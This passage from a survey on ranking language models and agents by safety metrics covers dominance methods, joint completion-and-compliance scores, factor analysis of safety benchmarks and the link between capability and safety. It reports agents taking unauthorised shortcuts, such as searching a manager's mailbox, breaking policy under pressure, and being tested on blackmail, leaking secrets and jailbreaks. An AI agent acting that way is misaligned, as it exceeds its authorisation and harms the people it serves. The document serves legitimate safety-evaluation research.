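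The formula for the independent version ignores the dependence between metrics, as Nitsure and colleagues say, but that dependence still affects the ranking. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.01, the equally weighted geometric mean gives model A a score of 0.01 in 10% of episodes and model B a score of 0.1 in 20%. Both score 1 in the rest. A has the higher average (0.90 against 0.82), while B is better on its worst tenth of episodes (0.10 against 0.01). The evaluator can distinguish the two models because the metrics are combined within each episode. Neither model dominates the other in the second order, which fits the earlier result that the choice between them depends on the harm.

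### Pairing the answers of two models

A portfolio still combines several metrics into one before models are compared. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares the full lists of scores directly. One model dominates another if their answers can be paired so that, in every pair, the first model's answer is at least as good on every metric. The paired answers can be replies to different prompts.

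Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem. Each pair incurs a penalty for every metric on which the supposedly better model is behind, and the best pairing has the smallest total penalty. If that total is zero, the supposedly better model dominates. Otherwise, the violation ratio divides that total by the smallest total possible when a lead by either model incurs a penalty.

Models A and D show how this works, with a penalty of 1 for each metric on which a model is behind:

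1. To test whether D dominates A, pair as many of D's failed episodes as possible with A's double failures, where D is never behind. That uses up 10 of D's 16 percentage points of failed episodes.
2. The other 6 points have to go with clean episodes of A's, where D is behind on one metric. The cost is 0.06.
3. To test whether A dominates D, note that D never fails both checks, so each of A's double failures is behind on at least one metric. The cost is 0.10.
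4. Penalizing leads in both directions costs 0.16, so the violation ratio is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375 for D over A and 0.625 for A over D.

D ranks first, as it does on separate totals, although A has fewer episodes with a failure. A and B tie, with a ratio of 0.5 in both directions. The comparison uses the whole joint distribution, but it sums the penalty over metrics and gives no extra weight to an episode without failures. An evaluator who wants A to rank first has to build that preference into the score, because a multivariate method does not include it automatically.

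The exact calculation is slow, and with many metrics it needs a lot of data. Rioux and colleagues therefore add entropic regularisation, which slightly favours pairings closer to random matching. This makes the problem much faster to solve and the estimate more stable, but the result is slightly approximate. They also replace the sharp penalty with a smooth one, which lets them prove that a bootstrap gives valid confidence intervals. The rest follows the earlier method, with pairwise tests and a Borda count.

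### The MixInstruct experiments

Both groups tried their methods on MixInstruct, a set of instructions with a reference answer for each and responses from 12 language models, including Vicuna, Alpaca and Flan-T5. These models are now far out of date, so the results are useful only for what they show about the methods. Nitsure and colleagues used eight automatic metrics and Rioux and colleagues nine, on samples of 100 to 5,000 items. The metrics measure text quality and have little to do with safety. They include BLEU and BARTScore, which compare a response with the reference answer.

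Both groups used ChatGPT's verdicts on pairs of responses as a standard of comparison. Nitsure and colleagues warn that win rates can overrate risky models. The main example is Flan-T5, which ranked sixth by mean win rate on the portfolio but close to last under most other methods.

The table shows Flan-T5's rank under six methods. The last column gives the number of model pairs, out of 66, that each method orders differently from ChatGPT's second-order ranking, counted from the published ranks. "Within answers" means the independent copula portfolio.

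| Method | When metrics are combined | Flan-T5's rank | Pairs that differ from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | After ranking | 5 | 17 |
| Mean win rate | Within answers | 6 | 16 |
| First-order dominance | After ranking | 8 | 11 |
| First-order dominance | Within answers | 11 | 9 |
| Second-order dominance | After ranking | 12 | 8 |
| Second-order dominance | Within answers | 12 | 9 |

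Flan-T5 falls more because of its bad tail than because of dependence between metrics. Second-order dominance ranks it last even when the evaluator ranks each metric separately. Switching from win rates to second-order dominance, without any joint scoring, reduces the number of differing pairs from 17 to 8. Combining the metrics within each answer changes the count by at most two pairs, and in the second-order case slightly increases it. With only 12 models, a difference of one or two pairs doesn't mean much.

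Some evidence favours using the dependence between metrics. Nitsure and colleagues found that the empirical copula agreed with ChatGPT better than the independent copula did, though it needed more data and took about an hour and a half on 5,000 items, compared with less than a second for the independent one. Rioux and colleagues found that their multivariate method agreed with ChatGPT's first-order ranking better than first-order dominance on either portfolio did. They hypothesise that capturing dependence is the reason. A direct test would be to shuffle each metric's scores separately among a model's answers and see whether the advantage disappears, since shuffling destroys the dependence but leaves each metric's distribution unchanged.

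The standard is also open to doubt. Agreement with ChatGPT is only indirect evidence of agreement with people. Nitsure and colleagues turn ChatGPT's verdicts into scores by giving a response +2 for each rival it beats and −2 for each it loses to. "Both equally good" and "both equally bad" each count as zero, so the reference scores don't show whether two tied responses were fine or terrible, which is the difference a safety evaluator would care about most.

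### The toxicity experiment

Nitsure and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to safety. Five open models each continued about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, ten times per prompt. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, then scored the text on six metrics: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

Joint scoring made little difference here. In the 12 comparisons that the published tables allow, ranking metric by metric and ranking by the independent portfolio gave the same order eight times. In three of the other four, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. First place changed in only one comparison, which used first-order dominance and showed the raters non-toxic prompts together with the continuations. MPT 30B came first metric by metric, and Llama 2 7B came first on the portfolio. The empirical copula gave much the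 same rankings as the independent one.

The choice of text to rate mattered more. On toxic prompts, MPT 30B ranked first and Llama 2 70B fourth when Perspective API rated only the continuation, but the two swapped places when it rated the prompt as well. A continuation can look harmless alone and still carry on an insult that the prompt began, so neither way of rating is obviously wrong.

The six metrics overlap heavily, since a severe insult is usually toxic and often profane too. That probably explains why the way of combining them had little effect. Metrics that measure different things, such as whether an agent finished its job and whether it followed the rules, offer a better test of whether the way of combining them matters.

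### Agents that must finish the job and keep the rules

Agent evaluators have adopted a simpler joint score. They count a task as passed only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. In the notation of *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a method for making web agents both safe and useful, C is 1 if the agent completes task i and P is 1 if it complies with the security policy. The joint rate over N tasks is

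Completion under Policy = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ × Pᵢ.

Joint scoring multiplies completion by compliance on each task. Multiplying the overall completion rate by the overall compliance rate gives the same answer only if completion and compliance are uncorrelated across tasks.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced this joint rate for 375 tasks in three business applications. Its rules required agents, for example, to ask for consent before deleting a record. Three agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation. The joint rate fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with the most rules, while the plain completion rate hardly changed. Joint scoring kept the agents in the same order but narrowed the gap between them, because the weakest, WebVoyager, seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

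Newer tests apply the same idea to more checks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a customer-service benchmark from Salesforce, each of 555 tasks has its own list of checks on the agent's actions, its replies and the final state of the records. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check. In one case, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. It passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their sequence, and only a doubled balance of loyalty points revealed the mistake.

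Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, they obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met the full list of checks in only 66.8%. In the 24.4% of trials that make up the difference, the agent did nothing forbidden but failed at least one other check. A safety score based on prohibitions alone would count those trials as successes.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) also reports a compliance-weighted success rate alongside the separate rates for success and compliance. Its tests put agents under pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority. High success rates under pressure often came with a sharp drop in compliance.

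The clearest change in ranking comes from a test in which nobody attacks the agent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The table shows five of the models. The last column multiplies the rate of completing tasks by the rate of staying within bounds, as if the two were independent.

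| Model | Completed | Stayed within bounds | Both | Product of separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 76.4% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 81.3% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 97.1% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

A different model leads the 13 on each of the first three rates: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on completion, Llama-4-Maverick on staying within bounds, and Ministral-3-14B on doing both. Maverick's lead is partly due to inactivity, since it completed only about a quarter of the tasks in runs where it broke no rule. Most of the tasks could be completed without a violation, since at least one of eight models did so on 86% of them.

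Cao, Zeng and colleagues measure the joint rate directly because the product of the two separate rates is biased when completion and violations are correlated. In their results, the product is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured joint rate for all 13 models and ranks them in the same order. Even a plain average of the two rates picks the same top three and reverses only 4 of the 78 pairs of models. More capable models went out of bounds more often, but within each model, completing the task and staying within bounds were close to independent. The scoring method may have contributed to this, since task success was judged from a record with the unauthorised steps removed.

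Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found stronger dependence. They ran three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and counted a success only if it also passed six checks. Four checks covered procedure, such as following policy and reporting data accurately, and two covered whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes failed at least one check.

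| Setting and model | Success | Success with all six checks | Product of the seven separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 55% |
| Shop, Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 27% |
| Shop, Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 10% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 38% |
| Airline, Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| Airline, Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% | 2% |

In the shop, Mistral leads Kimi on success alone but falls behind when the six checks also count. Cao, Driouich and Thomas correctly present this as a ranking reversal, but measuring compliance is enough to produce it, even without joint scoring. A plain average of the seven separate rates also puts Kimi ahead, by 84% to 74%.

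Their rule also treats every violation as equally disqualifying, as they acknowledge. Misquoting a baggage rule cancels a success just as an unauthorised refund does. An evaluator who thinks the refund is ten times worse would need a loss weighted by severity, which might rank the models differently.

Dependence between outcomes affects how good each model appears. Failures tend to occur in the same episodes, so more episodes are clean than the separate rates would suggest. For Mistral in the airline setting, multiplying the rates gives about 2 clean successes in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 9.

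## The case for keeping safety dimensions apart

Averaging and joint scoring both give each model a single number. Some evaluators object that safety metrics measure different traits, so two models with the same number can behave very differently. Much of their evidence comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, where researchers have long had to work out whether a set of scores reflects one ability or several.

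### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published what they believe is the largest psychometric study of AI safety tests. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and kept the 5,067 items on which the models' results differed. The last column shows the underlying trait, or latent factor, they assigned each benchmark to.

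| Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are marked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering benign requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (negative) |
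| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Text matching | Contextual harm |

They began with item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question at the same time. In their two-parameter model, the probability that a model passes an item is

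P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. When its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% if a = 3. "Ability" only means a tendency to give answers that score well on a benchmark, so a model can have high ability on HarmBench just because it refuses a lot.

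The estimates can be unstable with fewer than 200 models, whereas human tests often have thousands of takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that were most discriminating in one half. Those items kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

The next step was to use factor analysis to find a few latent factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with that factor, called loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 predict a correlation of −0.72. Among the 134 models with a valid mark on every item, one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

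Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01), so a buyer can learn almost nothing about how truthful a model is from how strict it is. Strictness is much more strongly correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

### Two factors or three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. On one standard index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors score 0.88 and three score 0.97. Another check, which keeps only the factors that stand out more than those in random data, gives three in one version and two in another. When they fitted the individual items directly, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. None of these checks favoured a single factor.

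The third factor might partly reflect how the answers were marked. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks marked by text matching, so a quirk of that method could make their scores correlate. The factor names can also mislead, since Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated traits.

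Other studies have found different numbers of safety dimensions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, which covers 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. The main dimension captured 7.37 times as much variation as the next one, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat safety as one trait. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was a borderline 3.31.

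These results are compatible with the three-factor study. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so a trade-off with over-refusal could not show up in it. The 61 configurations also came from only 16 base models, many of them run at several sampling settings. In a more varied suite, Wang and colleagues used rank correlations and found no factor that passed a comparison with random data, and they declined to infer a latent safety factor from their 18 models. The number of factors therefore depends on what the suite covers, and a small panel of models may not be enough to find any.

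A good fit to a single ability is weak evidence that a benchmark measures only one. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a single ability to each of six safety benchmarks, and the rankings correlated with ordinary pass rates at 0.97 or more. But both summarise the same answers, so they would probably agree even if a benchmark mixed several abilities.

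### Several traits inside HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that even one benchmark can mix traits. They examined the 81 AI models on HELM Safety, where HarmBench has 199 usable direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted statistical models with one or more latent traits and compared their log-loss on held-out answers, where lower is better. The best single-trait model scored 0.322, and a model with one trait per type of request scored 0.258.

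Direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293).

Combining different types of request into one score also affects comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, only one item still differed. They caution that the narrower matching could hide real differences between the companies, since it uses the same items it is meant to test.

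This matters for the HELM Safety average because HarmBench scores nearly determine how it ranks models. A model that failed every copyright request would lose 25 points on HarmBench and 5 on the composite, where GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 1 point. Stewart and colleagues would report the behaviours separately, though they accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that such a ranking is sometimes enough.

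A consumer price index combines rent and bread prices without assuming that they move together, and an evaluator can likewise add up different harms. The total may still be useful even though factor analysis shows that it doesn't measure a single trait.

### Counting one trait twice

If an evaluator adds the scores up, the choice of benchmarks determines how much each trait counts. The abilities that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure correlate at 0.89, so an equal-weight average that includes both counts the trait they share twice.

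Suppose an evaluator averages these two scores with a third that is unrelated to either, and all three vary equally across models. The correlation of the average with each refusal score is

(1 + 0.89) / √(3 + 2 × 0.89) ≈ 0.86,

while its correlation with the third score is only 1/√4.78, or about 0.46.

Near-duplicate benchmarks can determine which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) covers six capability benchmarks, two of which correlate at 0.96. Removing one of those two left the overall ranking almost unchanged, but the top model dropped to fourth.

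A high correlation between two benchmarks is not enough to justify removing one or cutting its weight. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives the example of two indicators of businesses' internet readiness, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The two correlated at 0.88 in 2003 but may still measure different aspects of adopting the technology. Two harmful-request benchmarks could likewise cover different dangers even if the same models do well on both, so an evaluator has to look at the test items as well as the correlation.

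### When refusal and over-refusal cancel

A stricter model tends to score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the three cancels part of the difference between strict and lenient models. How much cancels depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the suite contains.

Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of benign ones, while a lenient model refuses 85% and answers 90%. In this hypothetical example, each model's own score is the same across all harmful-request benchmarks.

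| Benchmarks in the average | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful, one benign | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Two harmful, one benign | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Three harmful, one benign | 88.8 | 86.3 |

The lenient model wins in the first row and the strict model in the last, although neither has changed its behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a suite with five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests and one that tests over-refusal.

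Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how coherent different composites are by averaging the correlations between each composite's members. They then tested how well 25 items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could recover the composite's full ranking of held-out models. A recovery of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

| Composite | Mean signed correlation | Recovery from 25 items |
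|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Harm cluster of five benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |

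The top and bottom rows contain the same three benchmarks. As scored, their correlations average (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3 = −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores makes both negative correlations positive, which raises the average to 0.78, and recovery rises from 0.79 to 0.96. In the full suite, recovery from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82 with the same reversal.

But the reversed composite measures strictness rather than safety, because it rewards a model for refusing benign requests. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on it, while one that refuses every harmful request and answers every benign one would score 67. Those two scores swap on the original composite. An evaluator who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones therefore needs the original composite, which is harder to recover.

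Coherence is therefore a poor guide to what a safety score should contain. Two copies of the same benchmark would correlate perfectly and make a very coherent composite, but the second copy would add no information. The low figures for the original trio are better read as a sign that the average hides a trade-off, which is a reason to publish the two sides of that trade-off separately.

### Sharing weight among similar benchmarks

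A more direct remedy for double counting is to make similar benchmarks share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions for doing this fairly. Every benchmark should keep some weight, near-copies should get similar weights, and adding a near-copy should hardly change the weights of benchmarks unlike it. The evaluator has to decide how to measure similarity.

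Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, built a working method for general AI benchmarks. A language model converts each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists shows how different the descriptions are. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where the sum runs over all benchmarks, including i itself, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. Each identical description adds 1 to the sum and a very different one adds almost nothing. With two identical benchmarks and one unrelated one, the sums are 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. Equal weighting would give the duplicated benchmark two thirds of the total.

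Lin and Lin tested the method on 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added four copies of one benchmark at a time and measured how many places the models moved on average, where less movement is better. In some tests, only a fraction of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies.

| Models with the copies | Equal weights | Shared weights, same for all models | Shared weights, set for each model |
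|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Splitting the weight equally between a benchmark and its four copies cut the movement by about two thirds when every model had scores on the copies, but slightly increased it when only 25% did. Each version gets a fifth of the weight, so the benchmark has only a fifth of its intended influence for a model scored on the original alone. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on.

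They also tested a rule from *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026), which extends the earlier theory to any distance measure. The rule gave the least movement when every model had the copies (0.14 places), but did little better than equal weights when 25% of models had them (0.65 places).

Duplicates also arise unintentionally. When Lin and Lin included another organisation's repeat measurements of 13 benchmarks, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. With weights set for each model and shared descriptions, their share rose only from 33.7% to 35.9%.

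The method made rankings more stable, but it was not clearly better than equal weights at predicting models' results on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Lin and Lin also did not test it on a safety suite, where similar descriptions could be misleading. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard are both about refusal, so the method might treat them as similar and reduce the weight of OR-Bench-Hard, the suite's only over-refusal test. The method mainly adjusts the weights of benchmarks with nearly identical descriptions, so HarmBench and SORRY-Bench might still count almost as two separate benchmarks. A safety evaluator could instead group the benchmarks by hand, average within each group and then decide how much each group should count.

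### Choosing one model without a single score

The obvious objection to separate scores is that they don't settle which model a buyer should choose or whether a regulator should approve a given model. Someone who has to decide quickly may make up their own average, which could be worse than a joint score.

A common proposal is to publish a profile, which lists each model's scores separately, and let buyers apply their own priorities. A company that runs an agent on strangers' emails may care most about prompt injection, while a medical publisher may care most about truthfulness. A profile is also useful alongside a composite. In the OECD's example of a technology index, Japan's overall score did not show that it was strong in creating technology but weaker in human skills.

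Buyers who want one number can declare their weights in advance. For the strict and lenient models above, let w be the weight on refusing harmful requests. The strict model wins if

95w + 70(1 − w) > 85w + 90(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 2/3. The buyer then only has to decide whether refusing harmful requests matters more than twice as much as answering benign ones. The OECD points out that weights in such an average are rates of exchange between indicators.

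A regulator may reject that trade-off and set minimum thresholds instead. In the test of unauthorised shortcuts by Cao, Zeng and colleagues, requiring agents to stay within bounds on at least 75% of tasks would exclude Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Of the other three models shown earlier, Ministral-3-14B completed the most tasks. But raising the minimum to 80% would leave only Llama-4-Maverick, which completed 27% of its tasks. Setting a threshold is as much a value judgement as choosing weights, and a small change in the threshold can have a large effect on which models qualify.

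The remaining option is a partial order, which ranks one model above another only when the evidence is clear and leaves other pairs unranked. The simplest version requires the higher-ranked model to be at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It ranks only 5 of the 15 pairs among the six HELM Safety models. Many of the other pairs are unranked because of a difference of only 0.01 points, and ignoring differences that small raises the number of ranked pairs to 9.

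More elaborate versions can rank more pairs. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) also uses the size of differences where the metrics provide it, and tests statistically whether a result could be due to the choice of datasets. Even the simplest version narrows the choice on HELM Safety. GPT-5 is at least as good as Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 on all five benchmarks, so a buyer who cares only about those scores need only consider GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

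## Whether capability belongs in a safety ranking

A model can score well on a safety test because its developer trained it to behave safely, or because it is good at tests. Some evaluators ignore capability and rank models by their unadjusted safety scores. Some adjust for it statistically, comparing each model with others of similar ability. Others count it as a source of risk and give more capable models lower safety scores.

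In a hypothetical comparison, a strong model scores 90 on safety and 60 on capability, and a weak one scores 70 and 20. If the evaluator leaves capability out, the strong model ranks first. But if models as capable as the strong one typically score 95 on safety, and those as capable as the weak one 60, adjusting for capability puts the strong model 5 points below expectation and the weak one 10 points above. The weak model then ranks first, even though it fails three times as often. If the evaluator counts capability as a risk, either model can rank first, depending on how much weight the evaluator gives it.

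A ranking adjusted for capability is of little use to a buyer, because the buyer's users will experience the model's actual failures. It is useful to someone who wants to know whether a developer's safety work achieved more than building a bigger model would have.

### How closely safety tests tracked capability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

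They put 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those results that varied most across the models. This sum served as each model's capability score and accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the capability ranking with each safety ranking. The table shows some of the results, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

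| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Answers correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to break its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
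| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

If the capability score explains 71% of the variation in its own 12 benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with the score at about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore correlated with capability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

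The two halves of BBQ correlate with capability in opposite directions, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and rates models as safer when they answer fewer questions correctly, which makes a strong negative correlation with capability almost inevitable. An evaluator who includes WMDP in a safety average is already counting one kind of capability as a risk.

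Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They had less faith in adjusting scores afterwards than in choosing metrics that exclude capability by design. Researchers studying how models cope with corrupted images had proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to metrics that didn't.

Their best example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the proper squared-distance rule described earlier, but it also rewards accuracy. If a model always states confidence c and is right a share a of the time, its expected score is

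(a − c)² + a(1 − a),

where lower is better. The first term is calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time but claims 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. One that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse despite its perfect calibration. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201.

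The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now long out of date. A correlation across models also partly reflects the industry's history, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Later studies have found weaker links between capability and safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' propensity for harmful actions, safety correlated with capability at only about 0.10. *PropensityBench* measured capability by a model's rating from user votes on LMArena. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site's ratings as an alignment benchmark, which correlated at 0.62 with their own capability score, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

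Leaving capability out of a safety ranking may also be getting harder. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), recent work is moving from counting only refusals to also measuring helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't fulfil a request. A more capable model will probably write a better explanation.

### Four metrics from one benchmark

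In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether four agent-safety benchmarks could stand in for one another. They kept each benchmark's own code and scoring method, and tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentHarm and R-Judge, though only five models completed AgentDojo. AgentHarm gives an agent 44 harmful tasks and measures how much of each task the agent completes. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe.

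Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran both tests themselves under one protocol instead of relying on developers' figures.

R-Judge's official metric is F1. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Its score is therefore

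F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program scores 0.690 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

Two of the other models have nearly the same F1 even though they make opposite errors. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the benign records but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labeled nearly everything unsafe and cleared just 4% of the benign records. Its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70.

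Whether safety seems to follow capability also depends on the metric. The table gives the correlations for the 20 models with all the necessary scores. Specificity is the share of benign records that a model clears, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
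| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

An evaluator who reported F1 could conclude that safety on R-Judge is largely capability, while one who reported specificity could conclude that the two are almost unrelated. Specificity is no better than F1 on its own, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score on it. Recall and specificity both depend partly on how readily a model labels records unsafe. Balanced accuracy averages the two, which cancels much of that tendency and leaves the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. This probably explains why balanced accuracy follows capability more closely than recall or specificity does. It also gives any program that always returns the same answer a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

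Correlations from small samples were also unreliable. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 on the first nine models, but at only 0.16 on all 20. The seven-model trade-off described earlier, between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, also disappeared when more models were added. Even the 18-model correlation of +0.02 is unstable. Leaving out one developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

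### What remains after adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues then asked whether a safety score predicts anything that MMLU and GPQA scores don't. They ranked the models on the safety score, on an outcome from a separate test, and on capability. They predicted the first two rankings from the capability ranking and correlated the errors of those predictions.

The outcomes came from three tests. The first measured success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The second measured how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The third measured how well it resisted forbidden requests made using three published jailbreaks. The brackets give 95% intervals, which Wang and colleagues calculated by resampling the companies that made the models.

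| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
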